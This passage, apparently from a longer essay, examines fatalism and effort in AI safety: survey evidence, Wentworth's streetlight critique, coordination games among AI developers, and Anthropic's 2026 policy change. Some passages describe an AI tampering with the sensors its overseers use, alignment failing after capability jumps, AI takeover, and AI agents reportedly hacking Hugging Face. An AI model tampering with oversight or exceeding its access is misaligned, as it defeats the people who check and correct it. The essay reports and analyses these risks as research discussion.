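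Billet and colleagues found that people who thought the end was near rated the risks as more severe and were more willing to support extreme measures. People who thought humans would cause the end also took the risks more seriously. Those who expected a supernatural cause were less willing to support extreme measures. These patterns remained after the researchers controlled for political conservatism, neuroticism, religious fundamentalism and a tendency to believe conspiracy theories.

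Chrysippus would have recognised the difference between human and supernatural causes of catastrophe. Someone who thinks a god has fixed the date of the end of the world sees it the way Chrysippus saw the day of Socrates' death, which would come whatever Socrates did. If humans are going to cause the catastrophe, they might still act differently and prevent it.

People can believe that humans are causing a risk without believing that they personally can control it. A person can be certain that a few companies and governments will destroy the world, and equally certain that nobody there will ever listen to them. That person has good reason to call the risk severe and to want the government to act, but little reason to act alone. Petrova reports no result for personal control, which is the belief closest to self-efficacy.

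People who thought the end of the world would be a good thing were more tolerant of the risks, as one would expect, but they were also more supportive of extreme measures against those risks. Billet and colleagues admit that this is puzzling. Perhaps some people just like extreme measures. If so, support for measures such as martial law is a poor guide to whether someone would do anything useful.

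### Which came first

These surveys can show that a belief and a behaviour go together, but not that one causes the other. *Experimental Tests of an Affective Pathway to Pro-Environmental Intentions* (2026) acknowledges that the evidence on climate emotions and behaviour is mostly correlational.

Suppose Omar helps with the dam campaign only because Nadia asked him to. He isn't very worried and has no idea whether councils can be persuaded. After six months of phone calls, he has seen photographs of the cracks and heard one councillor hesitate. He now worries more and has more hope of winning. If a researcher interviews him at that point, it will seem that worry and hope led him to campaign, when campaigning produced both.

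Something like this may explain an odd result in *The possibility of nuclear war*. Distress was higher among people who thought nuclear war was likely, but also among people who thought citizens could help prevent it. If believing that citizens could help simply calmed people down, the second group should have been less distressed. Perhaps they had become involved and so had more to be upset about, or perhaps a preventable disaster is more upsetting than an inevitable one, but a single survey can't establish which explanation is right.

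Inaction can also produce beliefs. Another of Nadia's neighbours never got round to coming to a meeting. When somebody asks him why, he says the council never listens. He may believe it, but he had no opinion about the council until he needed an excuse for not coming.

A third possibility is that something else causes both the feeling and the action. Carbon Brief reports that climate anxiety is more common among people who care about nature and those who regularly encounter information about climate change, such as scientists and teachers. Many of these people would probably do more for the climate even if they weren't anxious. In the pooled climate studies, the results that allowed for other factors averaged 0.26, against 0.23 for those that didn't. This is some evidence that other factors don't explain the link, although the studies allowed for different factors and none could allow for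 all of them.

Studies that follow the same people over time are better evidence of whether anxiety leads to action. Researchers can test, for example, whether anxiety in March predicts action in September among people who were equally active in March. Only seven of the 60 results in the pooled analysis came from such studies. In one study it cites, by Pavani and colleagues (2023), the link from earlier anxiety to later action had a standardised size of 0.15. This suggests that anxiety does lead to some action, but that the effect is small.

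Surveys also often miss people who have given up, because those people have already left. Suppose 100 volunteers join a campaign, and after a year half of them have lost hope. 45 of the hopeful volunteers stay, along with only 10 of those who lost hope, stubborn people who work as many hours as anyone. A survey of the 55 remaining volunteers would find no connection between hope and effort, even though 80 percent of those who lost hope have left, compared with 10 percent of the hopeful ones.

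### What this means for surveys about AI

This problem is likely to be worse in AI safety, where many people know each other and researchers can easily find a sample through an employer, a conference or an online forum. A survey of any of those places would miss the colleague who left the field to play video games, and the respondents with very high estimates of p(doom) would be the ones who had kept going. The survey could make pessimism look harmless, or even energising, when it had already driven others away.

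Neither the Harvard poll nor Billet's survey fills the gap. The poll didn't track what respondents did afterwards. Billet's survey covered five types of risk, and AI was only part of one of them, technological dangers. If participants were split evenly, about 280 people read about that type, and they answered questions about extreme measures in general.

A better survey would first ask for two estimates of p(doom), one if things go on as they are and one if people make a determined effort to change course. Someone who answers 80 percent and 30 percent is very worried but not a fatalist, while someone who answers 80 percent to both is close to being a fatalist. A survey that asked only the first question could not distinguish these two people. Researchers would then ask what each person had done in the past month, in enough detail to distinguish signing a petition from spending the month working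 on a bill.

They would also need to find the people who had left a year later, including those who no longer open emails about AI. Some will have moved to a better project, and some will have decided that the danger was exaggerated. The 2023 comment is about the people who still expect a catastrophe and have stopped working on it, and they may be the least willing to spend half an hour answering questions.

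## The charge that AI safety research avoids the hard problem

People who stay in AI safety can still give up on the part of the problem that first frightened them. John Wentworth, an alignment theorist, thinks most of the field has done this. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he says a large majority of AI safety researchers and activists choose problems because they are easy, whether or not humanity's survival is likely to depend on them. He compares them to the drunk in an old joke who lost his keys in the park but looks under a streetlight because that's where the light is.

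If Wentworth is right, few AI safety researchers chose their topics for the chance of preventing a catastrophe, and the field as a whole is making something close to a token effort, even if its papers are careful and its researchers work hard. Yudkowsky had already made this accusation in 2022, when he contrasted his own institute's failed attempt with picking "easy irrelevant fake problems".

### The part that critics call hard

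In 2022, Soares reviewed several research proposals to explain why he thought the field was neglecting the "hard bits" of alignment, though he found a few of the proposals promising. The hard bit he had in mind is what he calls the sharp left turn. In his companion essay, *A central AI alignment problem*, he predicts that AI systems will at some point start to work really well in areas far from their training, and will be able to reshape the world as humans do and chimpanzees don't. He expects their abilities to carry over to these areas without their good behaviour.

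Soares imagines developers who train a system on moral dilemmas and find that it learns the right answers as easily as it learns anything else. They also stop it from strip-mining the landscape in the video game Minecraft and conclude that alignment was easy. Then the system's abilities increase sharply, and it stops behaving well. If this is what will happen, success with today's systems is weak evidence that a method will work when it matters most.

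Wentworth's example comes from *eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK, the problem of getting an AI to tell people what it knows when they can't easily check. He thinks the deep difficulty is that an AI might tamper with the sensors people use to watch it. If the water gauge on Nadia's dam had jammed at a safe level, and her friend learned to inspect dams by checking his guesses against it, he would get good at predicting the gauge but no better at spotting a dangerous reservoir. Researchers who train an AI on readings it can tamper with have the same problem.

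### How researchers could drift to easier problems

Wentworth mainly blames selection. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on ELK, learns why it is hard, correctly sees that she is making no progress, and moves to technical work on AI governance. Bob spends the same months on *debate*, a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other so that a human judge can spot mistakes. He gets some small but tangible results, so he keeps going and funders keep paying him. Wentworth thinks Bob has made no progress on any problem that matters. But it is easy to see that Bob has made progress on something, and very hard to measure how much his work helps humanity survive.

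An invented example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose 64 people start on a hard problem and 64 on an easier one. In each round of grants, a quarter of the first group and three quarters of the second have results to show, and funders renew only those people's grants.

| | On the hard problem | On the easier problem |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 64 | 64 |
| After one round | 16 | 48 |
| After two rounds | 4 | 36 |
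| After three rounds | 1 | 27 |

By the end, 27 of the 28 people left are working on the easier problem, and nobody had to be anxious, lazy or dishonest for this to happen. Wentworth acknowledges that the same thing would happen if the easier problem were the right one to work on, so a field full of easy topics is no evidence that he is right about their value.

Alice and Bob may not be making a token effort either, since a field can neglect a problem without any of its members trying to avoid it. Alice noticed that her work was failing and changed course, as Nadia did when she dropped the petition. Bob might be willing to drop debate if somebody showed him that it couldn't help.

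Several researchers acknowledged the financial pressure in the comments on *The Field of AI Alignment*. They are a small, self-selected group, but they were speaking from experience of their own finances. One said that almost all junior researchers have an incentive to churn out papers for longer than they should, and that short grants requiring visible progress had kept the commenter from stopping sooner. A defender of MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with mentors, agreed that its scholars shouldn't have to write competitive grant applications so early, and wanted some of them to have a year or two to explore. Another commenter had worked on the hard version of the problem several times, isolated and unfunded, and had burned out each time.

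Wentworth thinks that AI companies select ideas in a similar way. In his story, a chief executive called Sam wants to win the race to build very capable AI but needs a safety strategy. He consults two thinkers called Eliezer and Paul. Eliezer's view rules out racing, but Paul's could, if interpreted loosely, permit it. Sam adopts a version of Paul's view and keeps racing. He may be cynical, or sincerely worried but bad at noticing his own rationalisations. The names clearly refer to real people, though the story proves nothing about them. But even a reviewer who thought the essay did more harm than good agreed that people at AI companies have incentives to think alignment is easy.

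### Whether researchers flinch

Wentworth thinks selection can't be the whole explanation, because he also sees individual newcomers turning to easier problems. He describes Carol, who is studying ELK when she briefly wonders whether anyone could solve it without relying on the sensors. She sees nowhere to start, and within seconds she flinches and goes back to something easier. She may justify this afterwards by telling herself that the easier version is useful progress, or that near-term AI systems will solve the rest. Most often, he thinks, she doesn't ask whether her work helps, because the people around her act as if it does.

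This part of the essay comes closest to the 2023 comment about people who make a show of trying and mistake it for real effort. But Carol could make only a token effort without being afraid of AI. Motivational intensity theory predicts that people will put little effort into a task that looks impossible, whatever they feel about it.

The evidence for the flinch is mixed. Wentworth cites a workshop on the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, in which people tried to solve levels in one go. Apparently they very reliably added an assumption that made the puzzle simpler and claimed it was impossible otherwise. But a commenter who teaches people how to think sometimes gets them stuck on purpose, and finds that they go quiet and seem to begin the real mental work. When another commenter asked whether researchers really flinch, someone replied that five years earlier they used to say almost openly that the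 real problems were too difficult and that they had to eat and have friends, which sounds more like a career decision than a reflex.

One commenter did think despair was partly responsible. Soares's institute, MIRI, had pioneered the kind of theory that Wentworth favours, and when it more or less declared defeat, many people concluded that anything similar was doomed. According to the commenter, people also respond to such extreme pessimism by thinking that "if they are right then we're doomed anyway", so they might as well assume that the pessimists are wrong. The schemer reasons the same way, but here the reasoning leads to ordinary research instead of a desperate gamble.

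### The quarrel over pretending to try

Members of the effective altruism movement, who try to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible, had a similar argument in 2013. Ben Kuhn complained that they were often only pretending to really try. One example was his own earlier plan to improve the world with software for checking mathematical proofs, which drew on the two things he was best at, mathematics and programming. In another case of the streetlight effect, he thought the movement's favourite charities worked in global health because it was the only cause with enough data to say much about, not because anyone knew it was the best one.

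Katja Grace took the other side in *In praise of pretending to really try* (2013). She used these definitions:

- **Really trying** means directing all of your effort at the actions that you believe have the highest expected value for the goal.
- **Pretending to try** means choosing actions to give observers the impression that you are trying.
- **Pretending to really try** means doing this for stricter observers, who ask whether your actions are the ones you should expect to do the most good.

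Grace argued that the movement should get better at pretending. Communities influence people mainly by letting them see and copy one another, so a community that shamed its members for seeking approval would lose much of their effort and gain little real trying. Even someone who reforms because of Kuhn's criticism is responding to social pressure. A pretender who keeps up with the latest advice can do a great deal of good, whatever their motives.

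Her defence depends on how well observers can judge whether an effort works. People could once look as if they were trying by giving some money to charity, but they had to do better after others repeatedly pointed out that this didn't achieve their goals. In charity, observers can at least count how many malaria nets arrived. Nobody can yet observe whether a method would control an AI far more capable than people, so observers may count papers instead. If so, AI safety needs better standards more than purer motives, and critics like Wentworth are useful when they supply those standards.

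Seven years later, Kuhn said he didn't think his criticisms had held up well. He preferred a response by Jacob Steinhardt, who argued, among other things, that the movement focused too much on "tried and true" options. That criticism is still fairly close to the complaint about streetlights.

### The case for looking under the light

One reader of *The Field of AI Alignment* had always sympathised with the drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight, since he will at least find them if they are there. Arithmetic supports this up to a point. Suppose the keys have a 10 percent chance of being under the light, where a search would find them 80 percent of the time, and a 90 percent chance of being in the park, where a search would find them only 5 percent of the time. Searching under the light then succeeds 8 percent of the time and searching the park 4.5 percent, so he should start under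 the light.

If he finds nothing, the chance that the keys are there falls to about 2 percent. A second search under the light would then succeed only 1.7 percent of the time, against 4.9 percent for the park. By the same reasoning, a large research field should work on tractable problems, but it shouldn't keep sending nearly everyone back to the same ones. Unlike a search under the light, work on tractable problems may also produce tools that help other people with the harder ones.

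Leo Gao made that kind of argument from the history of AI. For years, some language and vision specialists insisted that neural networks only matched surface patterns, so making them bigger was no progress towards real understanding. When OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, it was unclear whether its stories about unicorns were a step towards general intelligence or a curiosity, but they now look much more like a step.

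Wentworth replied that researchers can often tell in advance that work won't help. His test is whether the work is general enough to stay relevant after someone solves the rest of the problem, which would bring unpredictable changes. Gao suggested that interpretability, which tries to work out what is happening inside neural networks, might pass this test. Wentworth largely agreed. He thought the field would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if it had about ten times as much time as seems to be left.

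This concession considerably weakens Wentworth's charge. An earlier essay, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, called one form of interpretability probably the most broadly respected direction in the field. If that was still true when he wrote, researchers respected at least one line of work that he also thinks is worthwhile, and his main complaint about it is that it will take too long.

People also disagree about which problem is the hard one. A commenter pointed out that the lists of core problems Wentworth links to all differ, and that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, once published 27 disagreements with Yudkowsky's list. Most people must therefore be wrong about at least some of it, and someone who refuses to be distracted from the hard problem may work for years on an irrelevant one. The commenter guessed that this kind of stubbornness had set the field back about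 as much as streetlighting.

The sharp left turn is itself disputed. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* presents both Soares's case and the opposing one, that alignment generalises *further* than capabilities. It traces the disagreement partly to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise AI systems and how much the systems will do on their own, and its conclusion is mostly pessimistic. Another of Wentworth's readers made a similar charge against the theoretical work Wentworth favours, calling it "a castle in the clouds". That reader thought the field's biggest mistake was waiting too long to experiment on real models.

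### Asking researchers whether the field is on track

Surveys of alignment researchers can't easily settle the matter, because two people can say the field is off track for opposite reasons, and a survey that asked only whether it was on track would count them as agreeing. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* expressed scepticism about Christiano's research for being too mathematical. It predicted that people would align AI much as they had built it, by experiment and often by "dumb hacks". Wentworth is just as unhappy with the field, but he thinks it has too much work of roughly that kind.

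Researchers can also be pessimistic about the field but satisfied with their own part of it. When Wentworth tells people that their approach is utterly insufficient, he says, they rarely deny it and usually reply that it is still valuable, perhaps as one piece of a larger solution. He thinks they are protecting this belief, but it could be true. A useful survey would ask separately about the field and the respondent's own project, and would ask what finding would make the respondent drop the project.

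Informal estimates of how many researchers avoid the hard problem vary widely. One reader of *The Field of AI Alignment*, who had met 100 to 200 AI safety people in about two years, thought the vast majority were doing comfortable, tractable things. Another participant in the discussion thought about 90 percent of the alignment researchers they knew were doing work that looked promising for the big problem. The two had met different people and may well have had different ideas of what the problem was.

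### Testing the charge

Wentworth's essay is difficult to answer on its own terms. He assumes that most of the field is streetlighting, and sends readers who disagree to other essays. He also says that people who flinch from a hard problem will always find another rationalisation. Some surely do, but if any defence of a project can be dismissed as a rationalisation, researchers have no way to show that their project is worthwhile.

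Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped organise a theory conference that Wentworth praises, wrote a parody showing how easily anyone can be accused of having ulterior motives. He imagined a physicist called John who needs to write a postmortem of the field, perhaps to cover for a research programme with no empirical grounding. The parody is unfair to Wentworth in the same way the story about Sam is to its targets. Even if a guess about someone's motives is right, their research may still be useful.

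Recent events haven't settled the argument either. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, a defender of practical research could say that investigators now had a real failure to study, which years of theory had not provided. A critic could answer that companies have every reason to fix such visible failures, so safety researchers who work on them add little, while failures nobody can see remain neglected. Both points are reasonable, and neither depends much on the details of the incident.

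The two sides disagree more usefully about what to do next. In an online exchange in 2026, a researcher who leads a safety team at Anthropic sketched a plan that goes one generation of AI at a time and requires, first, that no generation takes over. The critic replied that nobody has a reliable signal of how close a system is to taking over, so the plan could appear to work until it failed. Wentworth lists among Carol's excuses the hope that earlier AI systems will solve the harder problems, but it is a serious plan if the people relying on it can say how they would find out that it was failing.

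Researchers could test Soares's prediction by choosing a safety method in advance and applying it unchanged to each new generation of AI systems. If the method failed whenever abilities jumped, people who trust practical methods ought to worry. If it kept working through several large jumps, the prediction would look less likely, though Soares could still say that the decisive jump hadn't come.

A serious researcher would also write down which assumptions a project depends on and what result would end it. Several of Wentworth's readers wanted people to publish their failures. If Alice published hers, her months on ELK would help the next person who tried it, who otherwise hears only about Bob.

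Funders have difficulty judging work on a very hard problem, because good work may look like no work at all. One commenter noted that Darwin and Einstein each went years without publishable results on their main question. Another proposed that funders use forecasts of what MIRI will think of a project in five years. This would discourage work that only looks good today, but it would also reward pleasing MIRI, which could be wrong about what is hard.

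Wentworth proposes recruiting people with roughly the skills of a physicist a few years past a doctorate, because they know enough applied mathematics to see how to approach the core problems. He blames effective altruism's student clubs for bringing in fairly ordinary science undergraduates instead. A commenter with figures from MATS replied that only about 20 percent of its scholars over roughly the last four programmes had been undergraduates. Another asked whether anyone had checked that physicists make progress on these problems, or whether they "just stare at the sheer cliff for longer". Wentworth says he has seen them find ways to start, but he doesn't compare them with anyone else.

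A funder could test several of these claims at once by recruiting applicants, including physicists, who want to work on a problem they consider hard, and randomly giving some of them six months of funding and others two years with no demand for results. If short grants are the main cause of the drift, the people with two years should stay on their problem much more often. If flinching is the main cause, they should drift away almost as quickly as the others, and physicists should drift less than everyone else. No participant in these arguments cites such an experiment. It would show why researchers leave hard problems, but not whether those problems were the right ones to work on.

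## How a group's expectation of failure lowers its chances

If MIRI's pessimism discouraged other people from doing similar research, as one of Wentworth's readers thought, then its prediction of failure helped cause the failure. The 2023 comment makes a similar claim about AI risk as a whole.

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton used a story about a bank to show how expecting failure can cause it. In 1932, a rumour spreads that the Last National Bank is insolvent, although it is not. Depositors who believe the rumour hurry to withdraw their savings, and others see the queue and join it. No bank keeps enough cash to pay everyone at once, so the Last National fails within days. The people who spread the rumour can then point to the failure as proof that they were right all along. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads people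 to behave in a way that makes it come true.

His other examples include two countries whose leaders think war between them is inevitable. Each side mistakes the other's defensive moves for offensive ones and builds up its own weapons in response, until the expectation of war helps cause one.

Merton's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy requires the belief to be false at the start. In his example of a bank run, if the bank had already been insolvent, the run would only have changed the date of its failure. Anyone who blames a failure on pessimism therefore needs some reason to think the effort would otherwise have succeeded, and nobody can show that yet for efforts to prevent an AI catastrophe.

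A prediction can also prevent what it predicts. Merton calls this a "suicidal prophecy" in a footnote. Most warnings about AI are meant to work this way. The warning that AI will probably kill us if these companies carry on gives people a reason to stop them. Those who believe it often also believe that the companies will carry on whatever anyone does, which is a reason not to bother. Pessimism about the danger can therefore have the opposite effect to pessimism about other people.

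### Why a threshold makes trust matter

If a depositor leaves her money in a bank while everyone else withdraws theirs, she will lose her savings. So if she thinks others believe a rumour that the bank is failing, it makes sense for her to withdraw too, even if she knows the rumour is false. Any joint effort that achieves nothing unless enough people contribute can fail in the same way, because people who expect too few others to contribute have reason not to contribute themselves.

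Nadia lost her vote on the reservoir five to two. Suppose two of the five privately agreed with her but voted no because they expected her to lose and didn't want to anger the farmers for nothing. With their support, she would have won four to three.

For a version with numbers, imagine five AI developers that can each slow down at a cost of 1. If all five slow down, each gains 4, but if even one carries on, nobody gains anything. Let P be the probability, in one developer's opinion, that the other four will all slow down. Slowing down is worth it on average if

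4P − 1 > 0

which means that P must be above 25 percent. If the developer trusts each rival independently with probability t, then P is t⁴, and small differences in trust matter a great deal:

| Trust in each rival | Chance that all four slow down | Average result of slowing down |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 41% | +0.64 |
| 75% | 32% | +0.27 |
| 70% | 24% | −0.04 |
| 50% | 6% | −0.75 |

Restraint is worthwhile for a developer whose trust in the others is 75 percent but not for one whose trust is 70 percent, even if the technology and what each stands to gain or lose are the same. If all five developers trust one another at 75 percent, they all slow down, which seems to justify their trust. At 70 percent they all carry on, and each can say it was right to doubt the others.

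The calculation assumes that the rivals decide independently, but real companies read the same news and watch one another closely. If the four rivals always made the same choice, 70 percent trust in each would mean a 70 percent chance that all of them slowed down. A public agreement, or an accident that frightened everyone at once, could therefore make restraint worthwhile without making any single rival more trustworthy.

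Requiring all five to take part also makes the example unusually fragile. Suppose instead that four are enough, and that everyone then gains 4, including a developer that didn't slow down. A developer's own choice now matters only if exactly three of the other four slow down, which has probability 4t³(1 − t). Slowing down is worthwhile only if this is above 25 percent, which requires trust in each rival to be between 50 percent and about 92 percent. Below that range, a developer carries on because it expects the effort to fail. Too much confidence can also make the effort fail, because a developer above that range expects the others to manage without its help.

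Merton doubted that people could break such a circle just by telling each other the truth. He pointed instead to the insurance that the United States introduced for bank deposits in the 1930s. An average of 635 American banks a year had suspended operations in the 1920s, and 2,276 a year in the period around the 1929 crash. In the twelve years after deposit insurance began, the average was 28. An insured depositor has no need to beat her neighbours to the counter, whatever she thinks they will do. (Insurance can't deserve all the credit, since Congress passed other banking laws at the time and many of the weakest banks had already gone.)

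A conditional promise, "I will slow down if all of you do," is the five developers' closest equivalent to deposit insurance. If each could check that the others were complying, none would risk giving up 1 for nothing, and even a developer with very little trust in its rivals could safely sign.

### When more trust would change nothing

Suppose instead that a developer that races while the other four slow down gains 5, because it has the market to itself. If the others slow down, it gains 3 by joining them or 5 by racing. If they don't, it loses 1 by slowing down and nothing by racing. Racing is better in both cases, so the developer's best choice no longer depends on P. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Even if the developer trusted its rivals to slow down, it would still race, because it would expect to win.

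Changing the payoffs would help here, but encouragement won't, because the expectation of failure isn't what causes the failure. With a fine of 3 for racing, a developer that raced alone would get 2, while slowing down would get it 3. If some of its rivals raced, it would lose 3 by racing too and only 1 by slowing down.

One way to tell whether expectations or interests are driving a real developer is to ask what it would do if it were certain that every rival would slow down. If it would slow down too, its pessimism about the others is at least partly why it continues now, but if it would carry on, it has another reason, even if its talk about reckless rivals is sincere. A company's own account of what it would do is weak evidence.

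### Experiments on shared risks

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) reports an experiment in which students played in groups of six, each starting with €40 of real money. In each of ten rounds, a student could put €0, €2 or €4 into a climate account. If the group's total reached €120, everyone kept whatever they had left. If it didn't, they risked losing all of it. A fair share of the target was €20, which left a student with €20 to keep.

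| Risk of losing everything if the group failed | Groups that reached the target | Average a student would keep if nobody gave anything |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 | €4 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 | €20 |
| 10% | None of 10 | €36 |

The students gave more when the risk was higher. A serious threat evidently didn't make them give up, at least when they knew exactly how much money would remove it.

The last column explains much of the failure. At a 10 percent risk, students did better by keeping their money, so those groups failed because contributing was against their members' interests. At 50 percent, keeping the money and contributing were worth the same on average. The 90 percent risk was the only one at which everyone was clearly better off if the group succeeded, and half of those groups still failed. Distrust may have been the reason, but they missed the target only narrowly, which doesn't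 look much like fatalism.

Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg then asked what happens when people are unsure about the danger. When groups knew where the threshold was, fear of crossing it made cooperation almost certain, even if they didn't know how bad the consequences would be. But when they didn't know where the threshold was, cooperation collapsed.

A player who knows that her group is €2 short can save it by paying €2. If the threshold could be anywhere in a wide range, the same €2 lowers the risk only slightly, which may be worth less to her than the money, so she may stop paying even if she fully trusts the others. The same problem arises with AI, because nobody knows how much restraint would be enough to prevent a catastrophe. Governments could agree on a definite limit so that everyone at least knew what was expected of them, but staying within it wouldn't guarantee safety.

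In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, Wang, Jusup and colleagues (2020) tested what happens when people tell each other how hopeful they are, which neither earlier experiment did. They ran a similar game with 351 students in southern China, in groups of three, seven or 11, with a 50 percent risk of loss. In about half of the groups, players could answer up to five yes-or-no questions between rounds, such as whether they expected to reach the target, and share their answers anonymously with one another.

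The groups that shared their outlook succeeded almost twice as often. The success rate rose from just over half to over 90 percent among groups of three, and from over 30 percent to 60 percent among groups of seven. Among groups of 11 it rose from about 10 to about 20 percent, but with only eight such groups in each condition, this probably means two successes instead of one. Two further runs, one in northern China and one with people from 33 countries, gave similar results.

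How groups failed is more relevant to fatalism. Nearly all of them fell behind early. Without communication, the shortfall usually kept growing, and groups that missed the target fell further short than 95 percent of failing groups would have if everyone had played at random. Many players seem to have given up. Groups that communicated but still failed kept trying and typically missed by a little.

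Wang and colleagues also linked pessimism to free riding. Players who contributed regularly tended to say they expected to reach the target and wanted more action, while those who often gave nothing tended to be pessimistic and fairly content with how things were going. The researchers suggest that free riders lost hope as the shortfall grew. But free riders gave little throughout, and the decline in their contributions was small enough to be due to chance. Some may have predicted failure because they knew they weren't going to pay. The questions also let players demand more from one another, so social pressure could explain part of the success.

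The players who communicated overestimated the danger and still did well. When asked whether they would lose their money if the group fell short, 61 percent said yes, although they knew the risk was 50 percent. The other groups never saw the question, so the experiment gives no comparison, but it suggests that a group can be pessimistic about what will happen if it fails without being pessimistic about its chances of success.

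### The claim that somebody else will build it anyway

In AI, pessimism about other people is usually an argument that restraint is futile, because a more reckless company or country will overtake any that slows down. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) complained that people worried about extinction had mostly dismissed slowing AI down without examining it. In her caricature, they spend fifteen years trying to design a godlike AI of perfect goodness and give up because it is too hard. When somebody suggests stopping the dangerous AI instead, they reply that this would mean coordinating a lot of people, and they aren't delusional.

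Her main objection was that people made enormous efforts to overcome enormous difficulties in technical research, but treated the difficulty of coordination as a reason not to start. She also suspected that people tend to treat any force that isn't zero as unlimited, and so conclude that a pause might as well not happen if it can't last forever. That reasoning is close to fatalism, and it is wrong for the reasons in *Whether bad odds are a reason to stop trying*. But she also collected motives unrelated to hopelessness. Some people hoped to live long enough to enjoy what AI might bring, some were friends with AI researchers, and some disliked getting in the way of other people's projects.

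Grace was describing conversations in her own corner of the field, as she says herself, and in 2022. PauseAI now campaigns openly for what she said people avoided discussing. Her analysis of the race has lasted better. She starts with a simple arms race between two players, in which building costs 1 and a player who builds alone takes 10 from the other. Building is then the better choice whatever the rival does. If anything that either player builds is certain to destroy everyone, building is never worthwhile. In between, suppose there is a 50 percent chance that building destroys everything, which costs each player 10. Your average results are:

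| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **You hold back** | 0 | −10 |
| **You build** | −1 | −6 |

Your best choice is now to do whatever you expect your rival to do, so you will both hold back if you both expect restraint and race if you both expect a race.

The game also gives different answers for the two kinds of pessimism. Let d be the chance that building destroys everything. With Grace's other numbers, a player should always build if d is below 45 percent and never build if it is above 90 percent. In between, it should hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is more than

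(9 − 10d) / 10d

At d = 50 percent, a player needs to be 80 percent confident in its rival to hold back. At 60 percent it needs 50 percent confidence, and at 70 percent only 29 percent. A higher p(doom) therefore makes restraint easier, because a player has less to gain by racing, but a low opinion of the rival makes restraint harder.

These numbers are invented, and Grace points out that human extinction is much worse than ten times the cost of building an AI. A larger loss would make restraint attractive at much lower values of d. The game also gives both players the same d, but a rival who thinks the danger is tiny will build an AI no matter how much it trusts you. Grace claims only that it is far from obvious that AI is an ordinary arms race, which seems right.

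She also questions whether being the only careful one is futile. In a more complicated model, a rival puts all its effort into speed, and your safety work helps the rival half as much as it helps you. If you put everything into safety, you are certain to lose the race, but you get the winner halfway to full safety. With the values she chose, including a 7 percent chance that an unsafe AI causes doom, that makes it your best choice. This model has no threshold, so your safety work helps even if nobody else does any. But this result depends on the winner using your research, and her friends doubted that a reckless rival would.

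As evidence that restraint can work, Grace lists technologies that people have held back for safety or ethical reasons. Countries have barely pursued human cloning, though they never explicitly agreed not to, and early researchers on recombinant DNA organised a moratorium on their own work. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, even though the disease was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. These cases refute the claim that nobody ever holds back a valuable technology, but they are less convincing about AI, because none of these technologies offered a company or country anything like the advantage people expect from being first to build very capable AI.

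### Anthropic's promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic gave up a promise partly because of what it expected its rivals to do. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had committed to pause developing and deploying its models if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before they reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead separates what the company will do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic no longer commits to following those industry-wide recommendations on its own.

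Anthropic calls this a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

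In an appendix to the policy, Anthropic promises to match its competitors' precautions, and to delay its own models until it can, if there is strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk. Anthropic also promises to delay if it is clearly in the lead and can't yet make that case itself, but only for as long as it believes the lead is significant. If a single competitor merely adopts a better precaution at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will try to match it but won't necessarily delay.

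Taken at face value, this means that Anthropic kept going because it expected its rivals to, and that it would slow down if they did, like a developer in the first five-company example. But Anthropic is asking for a lot of trust. Those developers should slow down once they think there is more than a 25 percent chance that all their rivals would join them, whereas Anthropic wants strong evidence about every relevant competitor and will judge that evidence itself. The belief that rivals won't slow down is also convenient for a company that makes its money by selling new models. Nadia's neighbour, who never came to a meeting, had a similarly convenient belief that the council never listens, though either belief could still be true.

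Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears, in which it pauses and reckless rivals go ahead, had not yet arisen, so it is like a depositor who withdraws money before a bank run starts. Whether it has contributed to a self-fulfilling prophecy depends on what other developers would have done. If they would have raced anyway, the old promise would only have taken one careful company out of the race. If some might have held back, the change gave them less reason to, since a developer that had trusted Anthropic at 75 percent might now trust it at 70.

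The new commitments could also help. They resemble the conditional promise that would protect the five developers from contributing in vain, and if every company made them, each would have less to fear from being careful. They wouldn't guarantee restraint, because each company could still wait for evidence that the others had moved first. The companies still lack an equivalent of the deposit insurer, somebody they all believe when it reports that the others are complying. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough. Anthropic kept an appendix of commitments related to competitors in version 3.4 of the policy, dated July 2026.

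### When AI models learn from the predictions

Predictions about language models may change how the models behave, because they learn from text that includes what people have written about AI. Merton thought that predictions could have this effect only in human affairs, since forecasting the return of Halley's comet doesn't alter its orbit. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards, on varying amounts of text about AI behaving well or badly. Extra synthetic documents about misaligned AI made the models misbehave noticeably more, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment scores from 45 percent to 9 percent. Later training to turn the models into assistants weakened these effects but didn't remove them. A gloomy essay could therefore do some harm even if none of its human readers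 gave up, although one essay is a minute part of a model's training data, and text about AI misbehaving isn't the same as a forecast that humanity will fail. The result gives people little reason to keep quiet about the danger, because developers can add documents about well-behaved AI instead.

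## Ways of working seriously when success looks unlikely

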